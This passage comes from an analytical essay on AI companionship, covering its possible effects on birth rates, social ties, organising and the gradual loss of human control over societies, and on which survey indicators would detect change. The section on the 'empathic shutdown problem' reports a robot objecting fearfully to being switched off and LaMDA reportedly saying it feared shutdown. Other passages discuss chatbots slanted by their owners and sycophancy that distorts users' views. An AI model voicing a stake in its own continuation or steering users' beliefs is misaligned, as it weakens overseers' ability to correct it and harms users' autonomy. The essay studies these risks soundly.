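A third case shows how easily this kind of research can go wrong. The American reality show *16 and Pregnant*, which began in 2009, followed teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015) compared areas where MTV already had many viewers with areas where it had few, and estimated that the show reduced teenage births by about 4% over the next year and a half. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner then found a similar apparent effect in years before the show existed. The original result also disappeared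 when they let birth trends vary with an area's ethnic make-up or unemployment rate. Teenage births were probably already falling faster where MTV was popular.

Broadband seems to have increased marriage or births in some places. *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates* (Bellou, 2015) found that marriage rates among Americans in their twenties rose where broadband spread faster, probably because it became easier to find a partner online. *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2019) found that fast internet in Germany led highly educated women aged 25 and over to have more children, and made them more likely to work from home or part-time. The study found no clear effect among less educated women.

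So a technology that takes up people's evenings can still lead to more marriages if it introduces them to each other, or to more births if it makes family life easier.

### Did smartphones lower the birth rate?

The most direct test comes from the iPhone's first years in the United States. From June 2007 to February 2011, only AT&T customers could use one. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile network covered more than 90% of people with 1,399 counties where it covered less than 10%.

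The paper estimates that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5% to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with mostly smaller effects at older ages. Applied to the whole country, this would explain 33% to 52% of the fall in the birth rate from 2007 to 2011. For example, births per 1,000 teenage women fell from 41.5 to 31.2. By the higher of two estimates, the rate would have been 34.4 without the iPhone, so the phone would account for 3.2 of the 10.3-point drop.

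Good mobile coverage alone doesn't seem to have been the cause. Verizon and Sprint also had large networks but no iPhone, and in 2008 and 2009 their coverage made no difference to births among women under 25. By 2011, after both companies had begun selling Android smartphones, teenage births had fallen in the areas they covered.

The demographer Jennifer Dowd isn't convinced, pointing out in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that AT&T had built its network where it expected to make money. In the well-covered counties, 66% of people lived in urban areas and median household income was $74,000. In the others, the figures were 28% and $56,300. The recession and housing crash arrived at almost the same time as the iPhone and hit many urban areas especially hard. If that made urban births fall faster, the comparison would overstate the iPhone's effect.

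Myers and Hooper tried to correct for these differences by giving more weight to the poorly covered counties that most resembled the others. One of their two methods left them with the equivalent of only 77 comparison counties. It also showed a 4% fall among women aged 20 to 24 when they pretended the iPhone had arrived in 2006. Their other method passed this kind of test, but Dowd notes that it had only a few years of earlier data to match. She suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures, which a phone couldn't have caused.

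The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Early iPhones had few apps, and even in May 2011 only 12% to 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned one. Myers and Hooper calculate that if young adults in covered areas had paired up at random, about 27% of the pairs would have included an iPhone owner. Births among these pairs would have had to fall by 14% to 37% to produce the estimated effect. Myers and Hooper reply that iPhones can also affect people who don't own one, because when a party doesn't happen, non-owners lose the chance to meet someone there too. That is plausible, but the estimated effect still seems large given how few young adults owned an iPhone.

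It is also unclear how the phone would have lowered births. Births to married women fell by 3.9% and births to unmarried women by 4.3%. If the iPhone mainly stopped people from meeting partners, we might expect a larger gap between the two, although fewer new marriages would also lead to fewer births to married women. The national figures on teenagers' sex lives don't fit very well either with the idea that phones lowered births by keeping people apart. Phones could instead have lowered births by making it easier to find information about contraception.

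In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) found that teenage births began falling faster around 2007 in many rich countries, including Australia, which had no recession at the time. In England and Wales, pregnancies among under-18s went from falling 1.3% a year to falling 8.9% a year. They link the decline there and in the United States to mobile coverage.

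They think teenagers reached a tipping point. Teenagers want to be where other teenagers are, so once enough of them socialise by phone, the rest have less reason to go out. After adjusting for each country's overall birth trend, they found a sharp fall in births among teenagers, a modest one at ages 20 to 24 and none among older women. But women over 25 have most of the births and so largely determine the overall trend, which means that adjusting for it would remove much of any effect on them. The result is therefore good evidence that something unusual happened to teenagers, but only weak evidence about everyone else.

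*Wide and Shallow*, a second paper by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), extends the argument to adults. It suggests that digital technology encourages people to keep many shallow connections at the expense of the few deep ones that lead to partnership and children. The paper presents a mathematical model of how marriage and births could fall in this way.

Smartphones probably had some effect on births among young people, but I wouldn't put a percentage on it yet.

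### What could AI romance add?

AI romance is more common among young adults than in the population as a whole. In the Elon survey, about 2% of American adult internet users had used AI for romantic chat. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. It also cites a survey in which about one in five high school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. We can infer little from this about how many students had one themselves, because a single well-known case could lead a whole class to say yes.

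The 15% figure is surprising because all of these people already had a human partner. An AI might affect whether they stay together or have children, but it can't have stopped them from finding a partner. Their use of AI could be a private fantasy that changes nothing, something the couple find funny, or a sign of an unhappy relationship.

AI could also affect many single people. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 30% of American adults were single, including 47% of those under 30. More than half of all single people weren't looking for a relationship or even a date. If someone in this group starts an AI romance, it may not delay marriage. The effect on marriage depends on people who would otherwise have looked for a partner or met one without trying.

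Some young adults say that an AI partner left them less interested in dating people. Of the 16 interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, ten were still in the relationship, four of them for more than a year. The other six relationships had ended within a year. Losing a few months of dating at 20 probably makes little difference to whether someone eventually has children, but losing several years at 33 could matter a lot.

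By a rough calculation, if AI romance made one woman in ten spend an extra year single between ages 20 and 40, the American fertility rate would drop from 1.57 to about 1.56. This assumes that the average woman lives with a partner for 12 of those 20 years, so average time with a partner would fall by 0.1 years, or 0.8%, and that births would fall in proportion. The drop would be smaller if some of the women had their children later instead.

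Permanent changes matter much more. If AI romance led 2% of would-be mothers to have no children, and their families would have been of average size, births would fall by 2% and the rate would drop to 1.54. American birth rates have fallen by about that much every year and a half, on average, since 2007. The drop would be a loss for people who had wanted a family, but it would be hard to see in national statistics, which can move by several per cent a year for other reasons.

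Men's choices also affect how many couples form. If a man stays in with an AI partner, the woman he would have met may meet somebody else, and the number of couples hardly changes. But if many more men than women withdraw from dating, some women who want a partner won't find one. This is the same kind of spillover as when a friend stops being available, but it could be harder to make up for, because most people want only one partner at a time and have fewer years to have children than to make friends.

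AI could also bring couples together. It can help a nervous person write a first message or practise asking someone out, and dating services could use it to suggest better matches. The broadband results support this possibility, since American marriage rates seem to have risen when the internet made it easier to meet. But unlike a dating site, an AI partner can keep a user happy without introducing them to anyone. The effect on marriage may depend largely on whether using AI to meet people or using it as a partner becomes more common among people in their twenties and thirties.

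## How might weaker human ties cost people control over their societies?

People who see less of each other could find it harder to organise, and whoever controls an AI could influence the people who confide in it. Both are plausible ways for a society to lose some control over its future, but there is little direct evidence for either. Automation seems a bigger threat, because governments and companies that no longer need people's work would have less reason to listen to them, even if people's ties to each other stayed strong.

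### Why do institutions serve people at all?

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. One is that people influence them through choices, such as voting, buying one product instead of another, and ignoring songs they dislike. The other is that these institutions need people to function. Even a government that never holds an election will soon run short of taxpayers, officials and soldiers if it lets its population go hungry.

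AI could make governments less dependent on their people, even if no one abolishes the vote. If machines produce most of the wealth, the government can tax their owners instead of workers. If machines also do the policing, the government no longer has to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their taxpayers.

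They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, although they may live as well as before or better. In absolute disempowerment, they also become less able to meet their own needs or direct their own lives. A population with generous pensions but no say over policy would be disempowered only in the relative sense, though losing the pensions could make its disempowerment absolute.

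The state, the economy and culture would all be coming to depend less on people at the same time, so people could not safely rely on one to make up for losing influence over another. For example, the state might redistribute income if workers lose their wages, and democratic culture might hold the state to account if it neglects its citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit calls this kind of reasoning a shell game, because each answer moves the problem to another institution.

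They could also weaken each other. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, written by one of Kulveit's co-authors in 2025, points to $100 million that OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were putting into lobbying. Companies with money at stake are already turning it into political influence, and this doesn't require a rogue AI.

### What AI could do to culture

AI companionship could weaken people's control over their societies by changing culture, meaning the beliefs, stories and habits that people pass on to each other. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to survive, so an idea that ruined everyone who believed it would tend to disappear with them. If AI systems write, spread and respond to much of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could last longer.

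Relationships are one of the ways people pass on culture. Affection has always been scarce because even very kind people have limited time and patience. AI can offer something like it to everyone at any time, at low cost. Kulveit and colleagues say that widespread AI companionship is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry about what happens when AI takes over companionship along with many other roles.

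Another concern in the paper is that societies take time to build up defences, which it likens to antibodies, against harmful media. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay that builds on the paper, gives everyday examples. Diets followed the spread of tasty but unhealthy food, and societies largely confined new addictive drugs to medicine. The essay's question is whether such corrections would come quickly enough if AI relationships spread fast.

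Some defences are forming, such as China's rules on emotional dependence and Character.AI's age limit. We don't know yet whether they work, but they came within a few years of ChatGPT's release, faster than the response to television.

Kulveit and colleagues add that network effects could make AI-driven culture hard to avoid. This argument seems more convincing for AI that sorts the news or answers people's messages than for AI companions, which people mostly talk to in private.

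In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that even if AI produces most culture, people can still steer it through what they buy, as long as they have the money. He expects that those who fall for addictive products will visibly do badly, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing.

That answer works well for a product that ruins its users, but less well for a pleasant AI companion. The user may be doing fine while her friends lose her company, so nobody looking at her would see a reason to live differently.

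### Would people find it harder to organise?

People often join a campaign because someone they know asks them. Suppose each member of a tenants' campaign persuades an average of 0.8 others to join. A campaign started by one person would then grow to an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or five people including the founder.

If people saw 12% less of each other, as in the earlier availability model, each member might recruit only 0.70 others, and the average group would shrink by about a third, to 3.4 people. With a 2.5% fall in contact, which fits current evidence better, the average group would shrink by about 9%, to 4.5 people. So a modest loss of contact could damage campaigns more than friendships, even without counting groups that collapse once turnout drops below some threshold.

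The calculation assumes that people recruit only those they meet in person, and that recruitment falls in proportion when they meet less. Many people now recruit by phone or online. AI can also help, by drafting a letter to the landlord or explaining which council committee to write to. One of the contributions described in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Fontes and colleagues, reviews digital tools for public participation. They argue that AI could make it easier for people to take part and help institutions deal with large numbers of comments fairly. But easier participation doesn't guarantee influence, because a council can process 10,000 comments fairly and still ignore them.

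AI companion users have shown that they can organise. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* describes how, when OpenAI staff answered questions on Reddit, users argued against retiring models they felt attached to. These people have unusually close relationships with AI, and they found each other and made a joint demand of a large company. But the demand was about their AI companions, and they might be less willing to organise over a local issue such as a bus route.

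Local groups began losing members long before AI. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* suggests that unions, churches and other organisations have become more like services, with members who pay a monthly fee and never meet. If that is right, AI companions may not be the reason some union members don't meet, because their unions stopped holding meetings years ago.

Weaker local groups don't always lead to worse government either, as Olken found with the village road projects in Java.

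### Would people hear less from one another?

Five employees of a restaurant chain might each notice some unpaid overtime. If they complain to each other, they soon realise that the problem affects more than one person's payslip. If each complains to a chatbot instead, all five may get good advice and sympathy, but none learns about the other four.

Knox and colleagues describe two ways reduced human social influence could lead to this problem. People who hear less about others' suffering may be less motivated to help. They may also feel less pressure from their peers to change their views, so a society's values could stop changing, which the researchers call value lock-in.

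Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI left people feeling they had talked enough about their situation, which gives the first of these fears a little indirect support. But nobody seems to have checked whether AI users' friends know less about the users' troubles. A chatbot might also tell the restaurant worker to ask her colleagues whether they have been paid.

Losing peer pressure could be good or bad, since friends may talk someone into a prejudice or out of one. A teenager whose neighbours despise him for being gay could be better off with a source of advice outside the village. The worry about frozen values is therefore strongest if AI replaces only the people who would have challenged a user.

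It is also unclear whether AI would make people more or less alike. Knox and colleagues suggest that similar chatbots could make everyone more alike. They cite a journalist who let ChatGPT make her decisions for a week and found that it steered her towards common choices. But agreeable chatbots might instead encourage each user's odd beliefs until people have trouble understanding each other. Knox and colleagues doubt that the two effects would cancel out. Both could happen at once. For example, people might buy the same furniture while believing in different conspiracies.

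### Who would gain the influence that friends lose?

AI can influence people who never use it, because their friends do. Suppose that on some political question, Maya's view comes 10% from an AI, 50% from her friends and 40% from her own experience, and that her friends form their views in the same proportions. The AI then influences her view directly, through her friends, through their friends, and so on. Its total share is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5² × 0.1 + …, or 20%.

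Tom doesn't use AI, but half of his view comes from friends like Maya, and through them he still gets about 10% of it from AI. If everyone else then took 20% of their views directly from AI and only 40% from friends, AI's total share of their views would rise to a third.

These percentages are invented, and they matter only if the AI pushes people in the same direction. If Maya's chatbot leans left and her sister's leans right, much of the effect could cancel out. But most Americans who use AI for company use the same product, ChatGPT.

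Some evidence suggests that chatbots can persuade people and that their owners or governments can slant them. Knox and colleagues cite several experiments in which language models were about as persuasive as humans. They also report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, misrepresented topics such as the status of Taiwan, and that xAI had instructed Grok to limit its mentions of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. They expect AI companions to be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because companions know more about their users and their users are attached to them. That is reasonable, but it is still a prediction. Kirk and colleagues found that models have been getting warmer. This might make users more willing to trust them.

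The best large-scale evidence on how often chatbots lead people astray comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for situational disempowerment, in which an AI risks distorting someone's picture of reality or leading them to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. They found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though it was more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships.

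One in a thousand conversations is a low rate, but a popular chatbot has so many conversations that the total could still be large. The study doesn't show how much the conversations changed what people did afterwards. It assessed conversations individually for problems, so it could easily miss a small slant that appears in all of them.

The researchers link these individual cases to society through work. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. The teams could win by being more efficient, even if their output reflects their human members' values less well. A newspaper whose columnists let a chatbot write their opinions might publish and sell more than one whose columnists write their own. This could happen without anyone feeling close to the chatbot.

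### Would people protect their AI companions from society?

Affection could make it harder to withdraw a dangerous AI, because people who care about it might not be willing to turn it off. Knox and colleagues call this the empathic shutdown problem. It differs from the question engineers usually ask, which is whether an AI would let people turn it off.

In one experiment, a small robot objected fearfully to being switched off. Participants left it on more often than when it made no objection, and many said they felt sorry for it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine sought a lawyer for the company's LaMDA chatbot, which had reportedly said it feared being turned off. Lemoine lost his job after revealing confidential information.

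Of the ways AI companionship could lead people to lose control, users' opposition to shutting down an AI depends most directly on their relationships with it. People don't usually campaign to save ordinary software. But refusing to switch off a robot that acts sad in a laboratory has no consequences, and users might feel differently about an AI that had hurt people. Some AI systems might also deserve protection, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge, and then their users would be right to object.

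### Fewer children, or children who learn from AI?

If AI romance lowered births, people would have fewer children to pass their culture on to, but the effect would be small. In the earlier example of women who never have children because of AI romance, the next generation would be only about 2% smaller, and the children who were born could still learn the culture from their grandparents.

Who raises children matters more. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues of children who lived with robots designed for touch and warmth. Within days, the children had bonded with the robots, which couldn't speak but comforted them when they were separated from their mothers. Jedlička suggests that children might increasingly see talking robots as family members.

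A child can find comfort in a robot, as she might in a teddy bear, without learning less from her parents. The worry would be stronger if children spent so much time with AI that they picked up most of their habits and beliefs from it, but this study provides no evidence of that.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main criticism is that gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out how societies behave. In these scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and little counteracts it. But people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

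Because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China keeps tighter political control over it, Jedlička expects countries to follow many different paths instead of one worldwide decline. Fear of advanced AI might even provoke a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

Some users may become attached to AI companions and defend the companies that make them. Others may feel that AI is managing their lives and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička imagines the two groups becoming opposing political blocs. That would be unpleasant, but a society fighting over AI would not be losing control without noticing.

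This is a fair criticism of accounts in which people put up little resistance, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and a studio that could make good films without writers would have less reason to settle. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a revolt could strengthen the existing order. So a lot depends on whether people resist while others still need their work.

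Jedlička relies on collective action to slow AI down, and collective action would be harder if AI companions had weakened people's ties to each other. Companionship could therefore make people slower to defend their power, even though it wouldn't itself take that power away.

Davidson also objects that if AI systems do what their owners want, a small group of officials, executives and investors will probably hold most of the power. He finds it hard to see how people at the top, with truthful AI advisers, would let themselves lose control. He guesses that everybody losing control despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes "very rough", and he found the opposing case more convincing than he had expected when he tried to write it out.

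One reply is that competition can push leaders into bad bargains, such as gaining power now in exchange for handing it to AI later. But for most people, it may not matter much whether they lose influence to a few leaders or to AI. A nurse who has lost her influence to twelve executives is hardly better off than one who has lost it to software, though she may have a better chance of removing the executives.

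Davidson also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, which assumes they can recognise it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether societies can still notice and correct such a problem. The fall in American trust and club membership since the 1970s gives some reason for concern, though the same societies have passed new laws on AI.

### Automation would be enough

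Imagining two countries helps to separate the effects of AI companionship from those of automation. In the first, everyone has an AI partner, but people still do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. They may be bad at organising, but the government depends on them. In the second, nobody has an AI companion and everyone has plenty of friends, but machines do almost all the work. People there could hold large protests every weekend, but the government could wait for them to end because it would need little from the protesters.

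People in the second country have less leverage, so automation looks like the more important cause. They might even be more politically active than people are now. David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, suggests in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people who live on state payments could become something like full-time activists, because their only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to give their group more.

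Institutions could also stop listening to people even if nobody is lonely. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes governments that come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive. They hand more decisions to AI, and people lose the ability to judge those decisions. Eventually nobody can challenge them, even though everyone still has a vote.

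Norway is a partial test of whether a government that needs its taxpayers less will stop serving them. Oil wealth pays for about a quarter of its government spending, according to the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, and the country is still a democracy. The roundup also mentions high rates of sick leave and falling test scores, but those aren't signs that Norwegians have lost control of their government. Norway still gets the rest of its money from other sources and needs people to run its hospitals, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed anyone.

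AI companionship might have more effect on whether people could regain their influence than on whether they lost it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way to restore it. Automation could cause the loss, but people would have a better chance of reversing it if they still trusted each other and knew how to organise.

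### What evidence would change the argument?

Some disagreements about AI companionship are about what counts as a benefit, and a better trial wouldn't settle them. *Why They Disagree* compares the arguments of guests on a popular podcast. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, pointed to reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute them, but questioned whether feeling less lonely because of an artificial partner counts as the benefit people want.

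Only 26% of the opposing pairs of arguments about AI and relationships contradicted each other, compared with 82% of those about whether AI threatens human survival, so many optimists and pessimists about AI companions could both be right. Evidence could count against the claims in the table.

| Step | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions weaken ties between people | Trials disagree; heavier users see somewhat less of others, but the cause is uncertain | Over several years, users and their friends keep as much contact as similar people without AI companions |
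| Weaker ties make it harder to organise | Television in Java and broadband in Britain reduced participation in groups | Places where people see less of each other produce as many successful campaigns |
| People hear less about others' troubles and face less pressure to change | Mostly a hypothesis from Knox and colleagues | Users' friends know as much about their problems as before, and users change their minds as often |
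| AI companies gain influence over opinion | Language models can persuade people, and some have slanted answers | Months with a slanted AI companion barely change users' views or their friends' views |
| Users protect AI systems that ought to be shut down | Users have campaigned to keep models, and people pitied a robot | Attached users accept the withdrawal of an unsafe model as readily as other users |
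| People pass on less of their culture to children | No measured effect of AI on births; children can bond with robots | Births don't fall because of AI, and children who use it learn as much from people |
| Institutions that need people less also serve them less | The comparison with rentier states; Norway is a partial counterexample | Governments keep responding to voters after wages stop being an important source of tax |
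| People can't regain their influence | None yet, since this is a forecast | People who have lost their economic leverage still force governments or companies to change course |

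## Which indicators would move first?

If AI companions weaken people's ties to one another, whom people turn to with their problems will probably change first. How often they meet would change later, and marriages and births later still. Existing surveys measure the late changes much better than the early ones. Several now include questions about AI, but few include a question about whom people went to the last time they needed somebody.

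### What makes an indicator useful?

Economists distinguish leading indicators, which move before a change in the economy, from lagging indicators, which move after it. For example, orders for new machines tend to fall before a recession, while unemployment often keeps rising after it ends.

To give early warning about AI companions, an indicator should:

- move early, while people can still easily change course
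- respond to AI more than to other causes, such as rents or a pandemic
- cover people who don't use AI, since they may lose company too
- have a baseline from before 2022, the year ChatGPT came out
- keep its meaning as products change

No measure does well on all five. Survey questions about AI can pick up a change within months, but hardly anyone asked them in 2015. Measures of friendship and family have long baselines, but many things besides AI affect them. The missing baseline matters more for questions such as whom people confide in than for AI use itself, since very few people had an AI companion before 2022.

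Even a small change in a question's wording can make survey results hard to compare over time. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, up substantially from 2024. But Pew used to ask whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and since 2026 it has asked whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could truthfully answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change may hide some of the growth. With the new wording, Pew found that the share was 49% in February 2026 and 51% in June, a difference too small to be sure of.

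Both versions give ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples. Someone who talks to a voice in her glasses in 2032 may not think of it as a chatbot. A question about purpose, such as whether people talked with an AI for company in the past week, would stay useful for longer.

### How warm are the models, and how much do people use them?

A company can make its chatbot warmer overnight, and researchers can measure the change before most users notice it. Anyone with access to a new model could repeat the warmth test by Kirk and colleagues on the day the model is released. They would need to keep the old replies so that another model could rescore them if GPT-4.1, the original scorer, became unavailable. They should also keep some prompts secret, or a company could train its model to be less warm on the test than in ordinary use.

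Measures of warmth show what companies offer, but not how much time people spend with it. The most detailed questions about use are in the US National Center for Health Statistics' *Rapid Surveys System Round 8 Questionnaire* (2025), which asks how much time people spend with AI for emotional support in a typical week, whether they feel a connection with it, and whether they would rather turn to a person or an AI. It also covers loneliness, get-togethers and club meetings, so researchers could compare heavy users with everyone else.

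According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Nonsubstantive Change Request* (2026), the agency planned about 8,000 completed questionnaires and wanted a baseline it could track over time. But the survey covers new topics each round, so the AI questions may not come back. It also draws a new sample each time, so it can't show whether a person's social life changed. And it might miss some regular users, because a man who chats with an AI about football every night might not call that emotional support.

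Companies could measure each user's daily minutes of use much more precisely, but they rarely publish such figures. Their data can also be hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, found that among conversations with user feedback, potentially disempowering ones became more common over time. The researchers couldn't tell why. People may have come to rely on AI more, or a different kind of user may have started sending feedback.

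Distress at losing access is an early sign of attachment. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who chose to say goodbye to the AI rated their sadness at parting at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 among those who didn't, so reported distress roughly matched behaviour. Those who felt more distress were also keener to have an AI companion in future, which suggests that distress might predict later use. When companies retire a model or a service breaks down, they could learn more by checking how many users leave and how many wait.

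### Whom do people turn to?

People could change whom they confide in before they change how much time they spend together. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic AI and in the four-week ChatGPT trial, participants' preferences shifted towards AI, but the time they spent with others didn't clearly change. In the French trial, however, contact with others fell within four weeks.

The use of chatbots for emotional support can change quickly. In surveys by the research organisation RAND, the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year (The Washington Times, 2026). Most did so without telling anyone.

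That is a fast change, but it doesn't show that chatbots replaced anybody. A girl who asks a chatbot for advice and then tells her mother counts the same as one who never tells her mother.

One way to tell whether AI is displacing human support is to ask users what they would do without it. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* describes a September 2025 poll of 353 Americans. Of those who had used AI for emotional support, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost the chatbot, and 17% said they wouldn't. The 74% figure is reassuring about users' safety, but these are also the people for whom displacement is possible, because they have somebody they could have told instead. The AI is more likely to be filling a gap for the 17%.

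A still better question would ask everyone about a real event, for example "The last time you had a serious personal problem, whom did you tell first?" The answer options would include a partner, a relative, a friend, a professional, an AI and nobody. The survey could then ask respondents when somebody last brought a serious problem to them.

The second question would cover people who don't use AI. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 adults has one serious problem a year and tells one other adult in town about it. Each adult then hears about one problem a year on average. If 100 adults tell only an AI, the average falls to 0.9, and someone who has never used a chatbot may hear about fewer of her friends' troubles. If those 100 tell the AI first and then a friend, the average stays at one.

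Surveys could also ask single people whether they have tried to meet a partner in the past month, and ask everyone whether they have tried to make a new friend. Pew asked single Americans in 2022 whether they were looking for a partner. A rise in the share who aren't looking could be an early sign that fewer couples will form, although people also stop looking because they are busy, discouraged or content.

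### How much do people see each other?

The American Time Use Survey is the best existing source on contact because its interviewers ask people who was with them during most of their activities. It also has a baseline going back to 2003.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' time-diary survey is less good at detecting the use of AI companions. It mostly records only a person's main activity, so an hour of chatting to an AI while cooking counts as cooking. An hour spent only on chatting might be counted under "playing games or using a computer", a category that also includes social media and grew from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. The results come out once a year, and when the 2025 figures appeared in June 2026, the average diary was about a year old.

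In July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked for comments on a plan to add survey questions about AI. It hopes to ask them for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). This would be the first federal survey to link AI use to a detailed record of how people spend their days. On the usual timetable, the first results would arrive in mid-2028.

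The planned changes to the American Time Use Survey are mainly about tasks. The official notice, quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), lists which tasks people use AI for and how AI use relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure, but doesn't mention companionship. Researchers could still compare how much time AI users and non-users spend with other people, but they might be grouping programmers with people who have AI partners.

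One extra question about using AI for companionship would separate them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has said it can't afford to expand the main survey, but outside sponsors can pay for a temporary set of questions. Official interest so far seems to be mostly in jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes three monthly questions about AI at work for a survey of about 60,000 households. A monthly question about companionship would be just as easy to ask.

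Some other surveys measure contact in ways that would miss a decline. RAND's *Social Connection in America* (2026) found that almost 70% of American adults get together with people they feel close to no more than once or twice a month. On the National Center for Health Statistics questionnaire, the lowest answer to a similar question is "never or less than once a week". If people answer the two surveys consistently, more than two-thirds of American adults are already in the lowest category. Someone who went from seeing friends twice a month to never seeing them would give the same answer both times.

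The share of invitations that friends accept might fall before the time they spend together does. Suppose Tom asks Maya to dinner, she stays in with her chatbot, and he asks Priya, who comes. Tom has as much company as before, so a time diary shows no change, but he needed two invitations to get one dinner. If this happened to many people, the acceptance rate would fall while total contact held steady. None of the surveys described here counts invitations. Researchers could ask people how many times they invited someone to meet in the past week, how many times someone invited them, and how many of these invitations led to a meeting.

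Surveys of help are more common. The Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 100 countries in most years, has long asked whether people have someone to count on in trouble and whether they have recently helped a stranger. RAND found that 58% of Americans think their neighbours are willing to help each other, but 62% never get together with neighbours to do something positive for the community. Beliefs about neighbours could stay the same for years after people stop helping, so asking what people did last month is better.

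### Clubs, trust and families

Club attendance should be among the earlier indicators to fall and formal membership among the later ones, because people often keep paying for a while after they stop going. Attendance could even fall before friends see less of each other, as seems to have happened when faster broadband reached British homes.

The General Social Survey has the best American record of trust. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, the survey has run since 1972 and avoids changing the wording of its questions. The 2024 survey included a few questions about AI in a new module on digital societies.

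The 2026 survey also repeats friendship questions from 2002, which cover how many people respondents have been in contact with over the past year and how many of those they feel really close to, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology Professor to Add Questions to 2026 General Social Survey* (2026). Two surveys 24 years apart can't show when a change happened, but the new figures would give later surveys a baseline. Researchers could get more questions added. Schoua-Glusberg and Bautista (2026) report in *Translation Methodology for the Spanish Version of the 2026 General Social Survey* that the survey had about 65 new variables to translate into Spanish, and in *Guidelines for Paid Supplements to the GSS 2026*, NORC invites outside researchers to fund their own questions.

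Births would be a late indicator even if governments counted them instantly. If a woman starts an AI romance at 25 and so never meets the man with whom she would have had a child at 31, the birth figures are unaffected for six years. She may then have a child with somebody else at 37, in which case the birth was only delayed. Until women her age reach their forties, researchers can't be sure how many births they have postponed and how many they have given up.

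Unplanned births are an exception, because they can decline about nine months after teenagers start spending their evenings differently. The iPhone lowered teenage births within a few years, if Myers and Hooper are right. Marriages come earlier than most births, but couples often wait years to marry, and events such as holidays can make the monthly figures jump.

The table puts the measures in the order in which they would probably move.

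| Measure | Existing source | How often, and how late | Does the source ask about AI? | Baseline before 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of models | Test by Kirk and colleagues | Covers models from 2023 to 2025; anyone could repeat it at each release | Yes | No |
| Minutes of social use | National Center for Health Statistics; company logs | Survey planned for 2026; companies publish irregularly | Yes | No, but use was low |
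| Distress at losing access | Elon survey; British trial | One-off | Yes | No |
| Whom people told about a serious problem, or asked for help | RAND's youth surveys, for chatbots only | Two surveys a year apart | Yes | No exact match |
| Whether people sought a friend or partner | Pew, for partners only | Occasional | No | Little |
| Invitations made and accepted | None of these surveys | – | – | No |
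| Time with others | American Time Use Survey | Yearly; about six months after the year ends | Planned for 2027 and 2028 | Since 2003 |
| Help given | Gallup World Poll | Yearly in most countries | Not in these questions | Since the mid-2000s |
| Attendance at clubs | National Center for Health Statistics | Survey planned for 2026 | Yes | Other surveys only |
| Membership and trust | General Social Survey | About every two years; usually out the next year | A few questions in 2024 | Since the 1970s |
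| Marriages and births | Official registers | Monthly to yearly; delay varies by country | No | For many decades |

The order is a best guess. A teenager might stop going out before she confides in an AI, and a couple might break up without either of them seeing less of their friends.

### Why loneliness is a poor alarm on its own

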